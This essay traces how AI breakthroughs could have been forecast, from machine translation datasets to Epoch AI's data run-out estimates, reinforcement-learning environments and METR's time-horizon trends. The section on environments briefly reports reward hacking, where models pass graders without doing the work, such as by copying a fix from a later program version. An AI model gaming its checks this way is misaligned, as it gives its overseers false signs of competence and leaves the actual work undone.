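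Translated sells translation services and the machine translation system that most of its translators used by 2022, so it benefits if people believe that perfect machine translation is near. For its figures, it chose six languages with plenty of data and left out every sentence that the translator did not change. As machines improve, more sentences need no change and are left out, so the average increasingly describes the sentences that machines still get wrong.

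*The path to signularity is not linear*, from Logrus Global, another translation company, objects to the straight line and argues that progress will get harder. That is a reasonable worry about any trend that can't continue forever, but we can't use it to predict when this one will slow.

If the 2022 trend has held, the average should be about 1.2 seconds by now. Translated does not seem to have published a figure since early 2023, so outsiders can't check this. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) would put the date at 2030, two years later than the original forecast. It is weak evidence of a delay because it is a short press article that may be repeating older statements.

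### Did the web announce it?

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Public web crawls hold large amounts of text in dozens of languages | 2012 and 2013 |
| General models translate without a parallel corpus | 2020 (OpenAI's GPT-3) |
| General models beat commercial translation engines at WMT | 2025 |

A forecaster who tracked only releases of parallel text would have missed this change completely, but tracking the growth of general web collections could have revealed part of it. In PaLM's data, the amount of text in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of accidental translations. A forecaster could therefore have predicted roughly which languages a general model would translate well by counting ordinary web pages.

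The date of the jump was harder to foresee from the text, which had been available for years before anyone trained a model large enough to use it. In Briakou and colleagues' experiment, increasing the model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on the same text raised the score from 12.5 to 24.0, a larger gain than either model got from the translation pairs. Growth in model size was the better sign of timing, though in 2020 no published curve would have converted it into a translation score.

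A trend forecaster would have expected steady improvement and no change of leader. It is impossible to say whether general models brought a jump as defined here, because WMT used new and harder texts every year and no fixed test covers the period. General models were "not quite there yet" in 2023, but they led the contest two years later. Anyone who had followed their results separately from those of the translation engines would have had those two years to notice the change coming, about twice as long as with the first neural systems.

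## 2016 to 2025: the claim that datasets set the timing of breakthroughs in every field

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge, the American physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that many major AI breakthroughs had been held back by a lack of good training data rather than a lack of new algorithms. His claim covered AI as a whole, not just translation. If he is right, forecasters in any field should mostly watch datasets.

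### Six breakthroughs

Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm was first published and how many years earlier the main dataset became available.

| Year | Breakthrough | Main algorithm | Age in years | Main dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, which infers words from sounds | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
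| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout, a way of searching through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts, which combines several predictors | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
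| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network, a design suited to images | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015 | Google DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| | **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

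He concluded that useful algorithms often sit in the literature until a good dataset arrives, and that building datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

The speech row looks doubtful. He describes the 1994 achievement as recognising spontaneous speech, but reading newspaper articles aloud is not spontaneous speech, and Microsoft did not claim human-level accuracy on telephone conversations until October 2016.

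### The translation row

The translation row is easier to check, and its dataset seems to come from the wrong year.

NIST's cut-off for training text was 1 December 2004, but entrants could go on collecting older pages until the test week in May 2005. Google could in principle have gathered 1.8 trillion tokens of older text that spring, so the cut-off doesn't establish when it collected its data.

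The slides that Och showed in September 2005, four months after the test, make this unlikely. The largest language model he described was trained on 219 billion words of web text, about an eighth of 1.8 trillion. He mentioned a trillion words only in his closing list of future sources of progress.

In August 2006, Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that Google had built a corpus of 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages. Google had started with collections of at most a few billion words and increased the size tenfold three times. The catalogue entry for the word counts from this corpus, *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006), gives their release date as 19 September 2006 but gives no date for the collection of the pages. Brants and colleagues published their results with up to 2 trillion words in June 2007. The collection that Wissner-Gross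 credits was therefore probably finished after the breakthrough it is supposed to explain.

At the rate Google measured for web text, going from 219 billion words to 1.8 trillion would have added only about half a point anyway, a small fraction of Google's lead over the runner-up.

English text did help Google, though in smaller amounts and mostly as news. Edinburgh trained its language model on 800 million words, while Google's experiments used up to 18 billion words of news. Google measured a gain of 0.5 points per doubling of the text, so that difference would account for about 2.2 of the 11.6 points that separated the two systems in Arabic.

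Och emphasized parallel text in Google's own announcement, describing the company's approach as learning translation models from it. The UN had begun supplying Arabic documents to the Linguistic Data Consortium by early 1994, so if these documents are taken as the key dataset, they were eleven years old by 2005.

The algorithm's age depends just as much on which date is chosen. Wissner-Gross counts 17 years from IBM's first paper on matching words, but the top-ranked systems in both languages in 2005 translated phrases. The earliest paper on that method in Och's reading list is from 1999. The best systems also set their weights to maximise BLEU, a technique Och had published in 2003. In his example, this gave a BLEU score of 20, compared with 15 when the weights were set to minimise the number of wrong words. On these dates, the algorithms were two to six years old and the data was eleven,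 so the data was older than the algorithms, the reverse of the order in the table.

### Choosing the starting dates

The same problem affects other rows. Wissner-Gross dates Watson's documents from their last update, a year before the quiz, although Wikipedia opened in 2001 and Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, began in 1971. He dates algorithms from their first publication, but by his own account five of the six winning systems used a later variant.

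If we count Wikipedia from 2001, the UN's Arabic text from 1994 and phrase-based translation from 1999, and change nothing else, the average age of the datasets rises from 2.7 years to 6.0, and that of the algorithms falls from 18.2 to 16.3. The datasets are still much younger, as he found, but the ratio of the two averages drops from almost 7 to less than 3.

One can reasonably defend his dates, because a system can learn only from the version of the data that it receives, and the Wikipedia of 2001 had too few articles for a system to win a quiz show by learning from it. By the same reasoning, though, he would also have to date algorithms by their later variants.

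### How old would the data be by chance?

A short interval between a dataset's release and a breakthrough doesn't show that the dataset determined when the breakthrough came, because researchers usually train on the newest large dataset they can get. If a field gets a better dataset every five years and breakthroughs happen at random times, the newest dataset will be two and a half years old on average when a breakthrough comes. That is close to Wissner-Gross's 2.7 years, even though the data had no influence on the timing.

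Algorithms don't go out of date the way datasets do. A 2014 image network trained on more pictures than its predecessors can still count as a variant of a 1989 design, so the algorithm's recorded age keeps growing.

In at least two rows, the dataset was also the test that defined the breakthrough, so the breakthrough couldn't have come first. Nobody could report near-human accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and the Arcade Learning Environment supplied the standard set of Atari games on which researchers compared their programs.

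The neural translators of 2016 are a good test of the claim because they learned mostly from old text. The idea of translating with a single neural network was 25 years old by then, and the large French–English web crawl was seven. Wissner-Gross's method would again suggest that data had been the limit, because the crawl was newer than the idea. But extra French text had barely helped earlier statistical systems. Comparing ages can therefore point to data even when most of the gain came from something else.

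Datasets may still have been important, but we can't work out how important from the ages. For that we need experiments that change the data and keep the method fixed, such as those behind the learning curves for translation.

### Datasets that no breakthrough followed

Wissner-Gross started from breakthroughs and looked back for datasets. A forecaster has to start from the datasets, and many translation datasets led to little progress.

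Franz and Brants, for example, expected Google's counts of word sequences in a trillion words of text to "advance the state of the art" and to let groups with small computers take part in large-scale research. The release filled six DVDs and listed the 1.18 billion five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times. But in SRI International's tests, web counts on this scale added at most a point or two.

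The UN corpus of 1994, the French–English crawl of 2009, and the billions of words of French and Spanish that Google mined in 2010 also brought modest gains or none that anyone measured at the time. Anyone who had predicted a breakthrough within three years of every big release would have been wrong at least four times in translation alone.

One can defend the theory by reading it as a claim about what is necessary. A dataset may be needed for a breakthrough without being enough to cause one, and on that reading an unused dataset is no more of a counterexample than an unused algorithm. I think this is the best version of the claim. It can be written as a simple rule:

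earliest date = the latest of (date of the method, date of the data, date of sufficient computing power).

A new dataset determines when a breakthrough happens only if the method and the computers are already available. A forecaster therefore has to know whether both are ready, but Wissner-Gross's table has no column for computers. They mattered a great deal for the table's chess entry, for instance. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for the purpose, and it is hard to believe that it won mainly because of a six-year-old collection of games.

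The Edge essay also contains a forecast that we can now check. Wissner-Gross suggested that, with existing algorithms and hardware, machines might within a few years write long creative works as well as people, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test, if trained on the right datasets of writing, exams and conversation.

Language models were passing many professional exams by 2023, so he was right about the direction and close on the date. He was less accurate about what it would take, because the models relied on the Transformer, which did not exist when he wrote, and on far more computing power than anyone was using to train language models in 2016. They also learned mostly from general text, so a forecaster waiting for a great dataset of exams would have missed the change.

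### When people build a dataset because they expect it to work

Researchers spend money and time on datasets when they think a method is ready, so a breakthrough soon after a new dataset may reflect their good judgement about the method.

*How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) traces the history of one such dataset, CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair, supervised the labelling at a summer school in 2008. Most of the labellers were graduate students. Krizhevsky later built AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. So the people who made the dataset already believed in neural networks and wanted something to test them on.

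They also chose a good moment. When CIFAR-10 came out in 2009, researchers could experiment with it on personal computers, and graphics processors were becoming powerful enough to train larger networks. According to Souza and colleagues, a lack of data held back deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) from the 1990s, and a lack of computing power also held it back until the 2010s.

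A supporter of Wissner-Gross could accept all of this and reply that if the method is ready but doesn't work until people build a dataset, then the dataset is what was missing. Souza and colleagues themselves argue that the open datasets were essential, because researchers developed their networks by testing them on these images. They examined 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 and found that papers using CIFAR-10 had a substantial early influence on research and that patents still cite them more often than comparable work. But citations measure influence and can't show what Hinton's students would have done without CIFAR-10.

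Whether datasets determine the timing of breakthroughs matters less for forecasting. If experts spend months building a dataset for a method they know well, that is useful evidence that they expect results soon. DARPA's collection of Arabic and Chinese text was evidence of this kind, but the UN's archives were not, because the UN translated its documents for its own purposes.

### Four sources of data

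In 2025, the American AI researcher Jack Morris made a newer version of the argument in an essay that the online magazine Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He summarized the recent history of AI as four breakthroughs, each of which let developers use a new source of data at scale for the first time.

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet |
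| Transformers (2017) and the language models built on them | Text from the whole web |
| Training on human feedback (OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022) | People's judgements of what good text is |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, 2024) | "Verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's output |

Morris argues that the methods were old. Language models learn by a principle that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information in the 1940s, and the way they learn from rewards dates from 1992. He thinks that if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers would have found another design that could learn from the web.

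Morris's main evidence is an attempt to replace the Transformer. Researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network, called a state-space model, and got it to perform about as well as the original Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that each dataset limits what any method can learn from it.

A dataset may limit how well any method can do, but a method can fall far short of that limit. Sennrich and Zhang took a neural translation system from useless to slightly better than the phrase-based one on the same small collection, only by changing its settings and design. If two good designs reach similar scores, both may be near the limit or both may have the same weakness, and we can't tell which from one comparison.

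Morris's theory differs from Wissner-Gross's in a way that matters a lot for forecasting. In Wissner-Gross's theory, the algorithm exists before the data it needs, whereas in Morris's the data often exist before a method that can use them, as the web did before the Transformer. Morris's theory fits translation well. Monolingual text became much more useful to neural systems after the invention of back-translation, and web pages in small languages became parallel text once software could match their sentences.

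But on Morris's theory, knowing that a source exists doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will use it. His candidates for the next source are video and robots. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and he expects Google to train on it once models become efficient enough or computers powerful enough. That forecast depends on computing power and methods, and he gives no date. He also says it is hard to know whether video, robots or something else will come next. Others would also include the simulated practice tasks that have grown out of his fourth source.

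### How much of the progress on ImageNet came from data?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to measure the contributions separately. It fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition systems tested on ImageNet and estimated how much of their progress came from each source:

- **More computing power:** about 45%
- **Better algorithms:** about 45%
- **More data:** about 10%

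Credit is hard to divide because the sources reinforce one another. Suppose an old system recognises 50% of the images. Either more computing power or a better algorithm alone would raise this to 60%, and the two together would raise it to 80%. Whichever is added first gets credit for 10 points, and the other gets credit for 20. Epoch AI used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each source's credit over all possible orders, so in this example each would get 15 points.

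The group also found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. More than three quarters of this algorithmic progress came from using computing power more efficiently, and only a minority came from using data more efficiently.

This is evidence against the idea that only data matter, but it is weaker than the 10% figure makes it look. Systems tested on ImageNet mostly learn from ImageNet's own pictures, so the amount of data had little room to grow. The analysis covers only progress made after ImageNet existed, so it can't show how much later good image recognition would have come without it. Wissner-Gross's claim is about that delay.

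Both could be right. A dataset may determine when a field can start to improve quickly, while computing power and algorithms may determine how far it improves in the following years.

### Forty-seven years of protein structures

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, and laboratories around the world have added to it since. By 2018 it held more than 140,000.

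That year DeepMind first presented AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Souza and colleagues cite it as an example of deep learning solving one of biology's hardest problems. AlphaFold won the field's regular contest, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The best entries in the hardest category had improved little in the ten years before.

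The interval is 47 years if measured from the archive's opening. AlphaFold's first version used a convolutional network, a design that was 29 years old by Wissner-Gross's count, so the data were older than the algorithm. Adding this case to his six would raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 9. The median would rise only from 2.5 to 3, so the pattern of short waits would hold, but the jump in the average shows how little we can learn from an average of six chosen cases.

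A defender of the data theory would say that seven structures could not have trained anything, and that the dataset AlphaFold needed did not exist until the 2010s. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, and cheap DNA sequencing had recently multiplied the number of known sequences. This is a fair point, but it makes forecasting harder, because the archive had grown steadily, roughly doubling between 2010 and 2018, and nobody had a learning curve to show what size would be enough.

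DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, is harder to explain by new data. It predicted protein structures with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements, a far bigger advance than the first AlphaFold had made, although the Protein Data Bank had grown by less than a fifth in the two years between them. Its network was new and built around the Transformer's attention mechanism.

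## 2022 to 2026: watching data supply or extending the trend

General language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other people, and the supply is limited. In November 2022, researchers at Epoch AI used this limit to make a data-tracking forecast for AI as a whole. They estimated when developers would run out of good text, a date that has now passed, and warned that progress might then slow.

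### When would the good text run out?

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text in existence.

They projected the growth in two ways. The first extended the past trend, in which the largest language datasets had doubled about every 15.8 months and reached 2 trillion words by October 2022. The second started from expected computing power. The best amount of text for a training run rises with the square root of the computing power, so a developer with four times the power needs twice the text.

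For the supply, they counted as high-quality any text that had passed some filter, such as peer review, an editor or the votes of many readers. They estimated the words in three large sources:

- **Code on GitHub:** 0.3 to 4.2 trillion
- **Scientific papers:** 0.6 to 1 trillion
- **Digitised books:** 0.6 to 1.8 trillion

These sources made up an estimated 30% to 50% of a good training set, so scaling up from them gave a total stock of about 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion). The group expected this stock to grow by only 4% to 5% a year.

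By a rough calculation, going from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion takes 2.2 doublings, or 34 months, which gives a date of August 2025. The group's full model, which allowed for uncertainty in every input, gave earlier dates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Supply | Run-out date from past growth | Run-out date from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | Mid-2024 (mid-2023 to late 2025) | Early 2024 (early 2023 to spring 2025) |
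| Lower-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

In 2024 Epoch AI revised the forecast, raising the estimated stock of usable public text from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, or 240 trillion words. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which increased the estimate fivefold. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

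The new forecast gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The central date was 2028 if they chose the best balance between model size and amount of text. Many developers prefer smaller models trained on more text, because these are cheaper to run. Training on 5 times as much text as the best balance moved the date to 2027, and 100 times as much moved it to 2025.

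A stock thirty times as large therefore delayed the date by only about four years. When use grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated supply changes the date relatively little. At the 2022 rate of growth, a twofold error shifts it by 16 months.

### What happened when the date came

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the good text ran out in 2024. But progress sped up, rather than slowing as predicted.

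The evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025. It combines each model's results on at least four of more than three dozen tests into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) has 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models of the older kind.

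Learning from text does not seem to have stalled either. Late in 2026, OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, departed from their earlier trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls this change an acceleration. Two broader indices stayed on trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

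The 2022 group had foreseen most of this as a possibility. Their reasons the forecast might fail included better ways to extract good text from poor sources, synthetic data, and methods that need less data. Their estimate of the stock was reasonable by the definition of good text used at the time, but that definition changed.

Epoch AI's 2024 revision also noted that AI-generated text had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained to solve mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. A reader of the revision could have predicted the fields in which models would improve, but not the date or the size of the gain.

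### How an environment teaches

Checkable problems are the simplest form of what developers now call reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and is rewarded according to an automatic check of its success. Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and they describe typical environments. In one, the model has to repair a program, and the grader runs tests that failed before the repair. In another, the model searches a copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates.

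A page of text teaches a model something at every word, because there is always a next word to predict. An environment gives only a score for each attempt, so the model has to learn by comparing attempts. In its simplest form this works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, say 64.
2. The grader gives each success 1 and each failure 0. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.031.
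3. The program subtracts the average from each score. Successes get +0.969 and failures −0.031.
4. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones slightly less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

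This makes the supply of environments harder to measure than the supply of sentence pairs. A collection of tasks may be useless for training this year's model, valuable for next year's and no longer useful the year after, so a forecaster needs to know how often the model already succeeds at them.

Bad tasks can also do harm. A model sometimes passes the grader without doing the work, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the same program. Suppliers call this reward hacking and have named it their main quality problem.

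Prices give an idea of the scale.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

A laboratory that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual non-exclusive prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

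### Did abilities rise first where the environments were?

Mathematics and coding came first because their tasks are plentiful and easy to check. If environments drive progress, scores in these two fields should have risen above the old trend before scores in other fields did.

As far as anyone has measured, AI capabilities did accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, repeatedly fitting each curve to the early scores and checking how well it predicted the later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the capabilities index, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics tests. On all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

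The mathematics index shows how such a scale works. Each question j has a difficulty bⱼ and a number aⱼ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. The researchers chose the abilities and difficulties that best matched all the recorded answers, which let them compare models that had taken different tests.

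The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, shows no speed-up. The test also involves programming, but the model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training has not concentrated on conditions like these. That would fit the theory well, but only about a year of scores predates the reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could have been missed.

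*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, added tasks that are hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on evaluation design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

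So ability rose faster where practice was easy to check, and more slowly elsewhere. Three things make it hard to credit the environments alone:

- Models began to reason at length, and to use far more computing power for each answer, in the same months.
- Work that is easy to check is easy to test as well as to practise, so the available measures are mostly about the fields that had environments.
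- Laboratories buy environments for fields where they expect to succeed, so a purchase, like the making of CIFAR-10, partly reflects the buyer's own forecast.

A new test of the theory has already started. The suppliers told Barber and Denain that their main area of growth was office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. If the data-tracking method works, scores on office software should be the next to rise above their trend.

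### A case of data taken away

The Chinese company Moonshot has done something close to a controlled experiment. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, after removing material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. It also trained a version with that material and compared the two. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the shares of tasks solved on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

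| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the cyberattack material | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The released model kept 47.7 percentage points of the full 57.2-point gain, so the removed material accounts for the other 9.5 points, or a sixth of the gain. The material seems more important when measured by failures, because the released model failed on twice as many tasks (19% against 9.5%).

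The rest of the improvement came from elsewhere. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Ordinary coding tasks also teach the general skill in reading and writing programs that is needed to find and exploit a flaw.

The result resembles that of the PaLM experiment, in which the larger model lost less than a tenth of its score when trained without the accidental translations. Both models could do much of the task without the data that seemed best suited to it.

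The hacking score more than doubled, though a forecaster who knew only about the removal would have expected it to stagnate or fall. Withholding data is a weak way to keep a skill out of a model that is improving quickly at related skills. The removal still reduced the skill, and the released model solved fewer tasks than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%.

### Robots: plenty of video, few recordings

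Jack Morris names robots as one of the next big sources of data, but robot data is scarce. Epoch AI counts a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so matching its estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public text would take 10 trillion seconds of video, or about 317,000 years.

If a company had 10,000 robots, each recording for eight hours a day, they would make 3,333 years of video a year. At that rate, they would need 95 years to match the whole stock of text, but less than ten months to match the largest text collection of 2022, which had 2 trillion words. Whether the gap is small or too large to close depends on how much data is enough, and only a learning curve for robots could show that.

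The conversion from video to text is also crude. Much of a recording shows a robot arm in front of an unchanging table, so a model may learn less from a second of it than from 30 tokens of good prose.

Ordinary video can't replace recordings from working robots. YouTube gains about 30,000 years of video a year, at 500 hours uploaded every minute, but a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record the forces and joint commands a robot would need. Video is to robots roughly what monolingual text was to machine translation, and robot recordings are the equivalent of parallel text.

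If the comparison holds, a jump could come in two ways. One is a method that extracts movements from ordinary video, as back-translation made sentence pairs out of monolingual text. It would be nearly impossible to predict the timing of such a method from the supply of video. The other is a large number of robots at work, which outsiders can count. Villalobos and colleagues similarly noted in 2022 that widespread use of self-driving cars would produce an unprecedented amount of road video.

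Some investors prefer data from the physical world for another reason. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhan argued that environments built by people contain their opinions about what counts as success, which a model can learn to exploit, and that physical measurements are harder to exploit. Zhan named Skild, which trains robots on real-world feedback, and Periodic Labs, which checks new materials by experiment. Physical data is slower to collect, because a real robot folds one shirt at a time, while a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a simulated spreadsheet at once.

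### The record of the task-length line

Trend extrapolation has worked better in recent years, provided the forecaster chose the right trend. The most widely followed is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and measures difficulty by the time people needed. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours and most of the ten-minute ones.

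In March 2025 METR published a smooth trend in which the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). By the time METR updated its test in January 2026, the horizon was doubling faster among the newest models, so a forecaster could extend either the trend since 2019 or the faster recent one.

The online guide *AI Doubling Rate* used the old rate. Starting from 5-hour tasks in November 2025, it projected 10-hour tasks for June 2026 and 40-hour tasks, a working week, for August 2027. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used the recent rate of about tenfold growth a year and projected week-long tasks by late 2026.

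| Date | Old rate, doubling every 7 months | Recent rate, tenfold a year | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 9 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 16 hours | 50 hours | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the last measurement and gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. The old trend line predicted the week-long task nine months too late, and the recent one was about right.

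The comparison is inexact because METR has changed its set of tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. People had completed and timed only five of the set's 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such estimates matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time is therefore more reliable for forecasting than a claim that a model can do a week's work. However, he could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder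 tasks, and if they did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

At least one forecast made by extending a trend was out of date within months. It concerned a model's time horizon, here meaning how long a task the model can manage when it must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Using seven years of scores, up to April 2026, one group's median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

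Forecasters can also go wrong by reading too much into a trend line that fits well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such projections with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap grew between June and October. The lines predicted scores on well-defined tasks, while the companies' own work is far messier. Translation had a milder version of this problem when Microsoft's system tied with professionals on single sentences but lost to them on whole articles.

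### The capabilities index: one break, then a straight line

The index shows clearly what trend extrapolation can and can't do. Consider two forecasts for June 2026.

- **From June 2024.** The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 130 points. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, the best score two years later would be 142.
- **From August 2025.** The first reasoning models had appeared in September 2024 with 136.6 points, and GPT-5 had 150. A line through these two scores rises by 14.8 points a year and gives 162.4 for June 2026.

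The best score that June was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The earlier forecast was 20 points too low, equal to more than three years of progress at the old rate. The later forecast was within a tenth of a point, which was partly luck, since the index has a margin of error of about 3 points.

The break was a jump by the definition used here. On the day it came out, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 5 points above the old trend line, equal to nearly a year of progress at the earlier rate. The jump to neural translators could be seen coming in their scores about a year in advance, but the reasoning models were ahead from their first public score, so nobody could have foreseen the break by charting published results.

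A second break in the trend may now be under way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research, and its estimate includes unreleased models. If METR is right, extending the straight line that worked from 2025 to mid-2026 will soon give forecasts that are too low.

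Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* seem to have allowed for some of this. They put a 29% chance on 170 to 175, the most likely range, and 33% on anything higher. Extending the 14-point line from June gives just over 170 for the end of December. The market is still open. Epoch AI changed the index's method in November, according to its *Our latest work*, so old and new scores may not match exactly.

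### What an outsider can watch

In 2005, a translation researcher could read a catalogue of nearly every public corpus. The market for environments has no catalogue, but some evidence of it is available.

Barber has compiled a list of startups that build environments, and older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing now sell them too. The fields these companies advertise show what laboratories want. Revenue is a rougher sign of demand. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, at more than $1.4 billion.

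**Hiring.** Anthropic and xAI have advertised for people to build environments themselves. Such advertisements often name the field.

Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Such firms know their own products well enough to help write good tasks, though the terms of these partnerships are private. Companies can also restrict access, as Amazon has by suing the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocking most AI agents from its site.

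The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments and offers bounties for new ones, which shows some of the fields in demand.

These signs can suggest which capabilities will improve and perhaps roughly when. None of them shows how performance will improve with more data, and the most useful facts stay private. Laboratories increasingly build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even companies that sell tasks to laboratories often don't know whether a customer uses them for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce worked solutions for the model to imitate.

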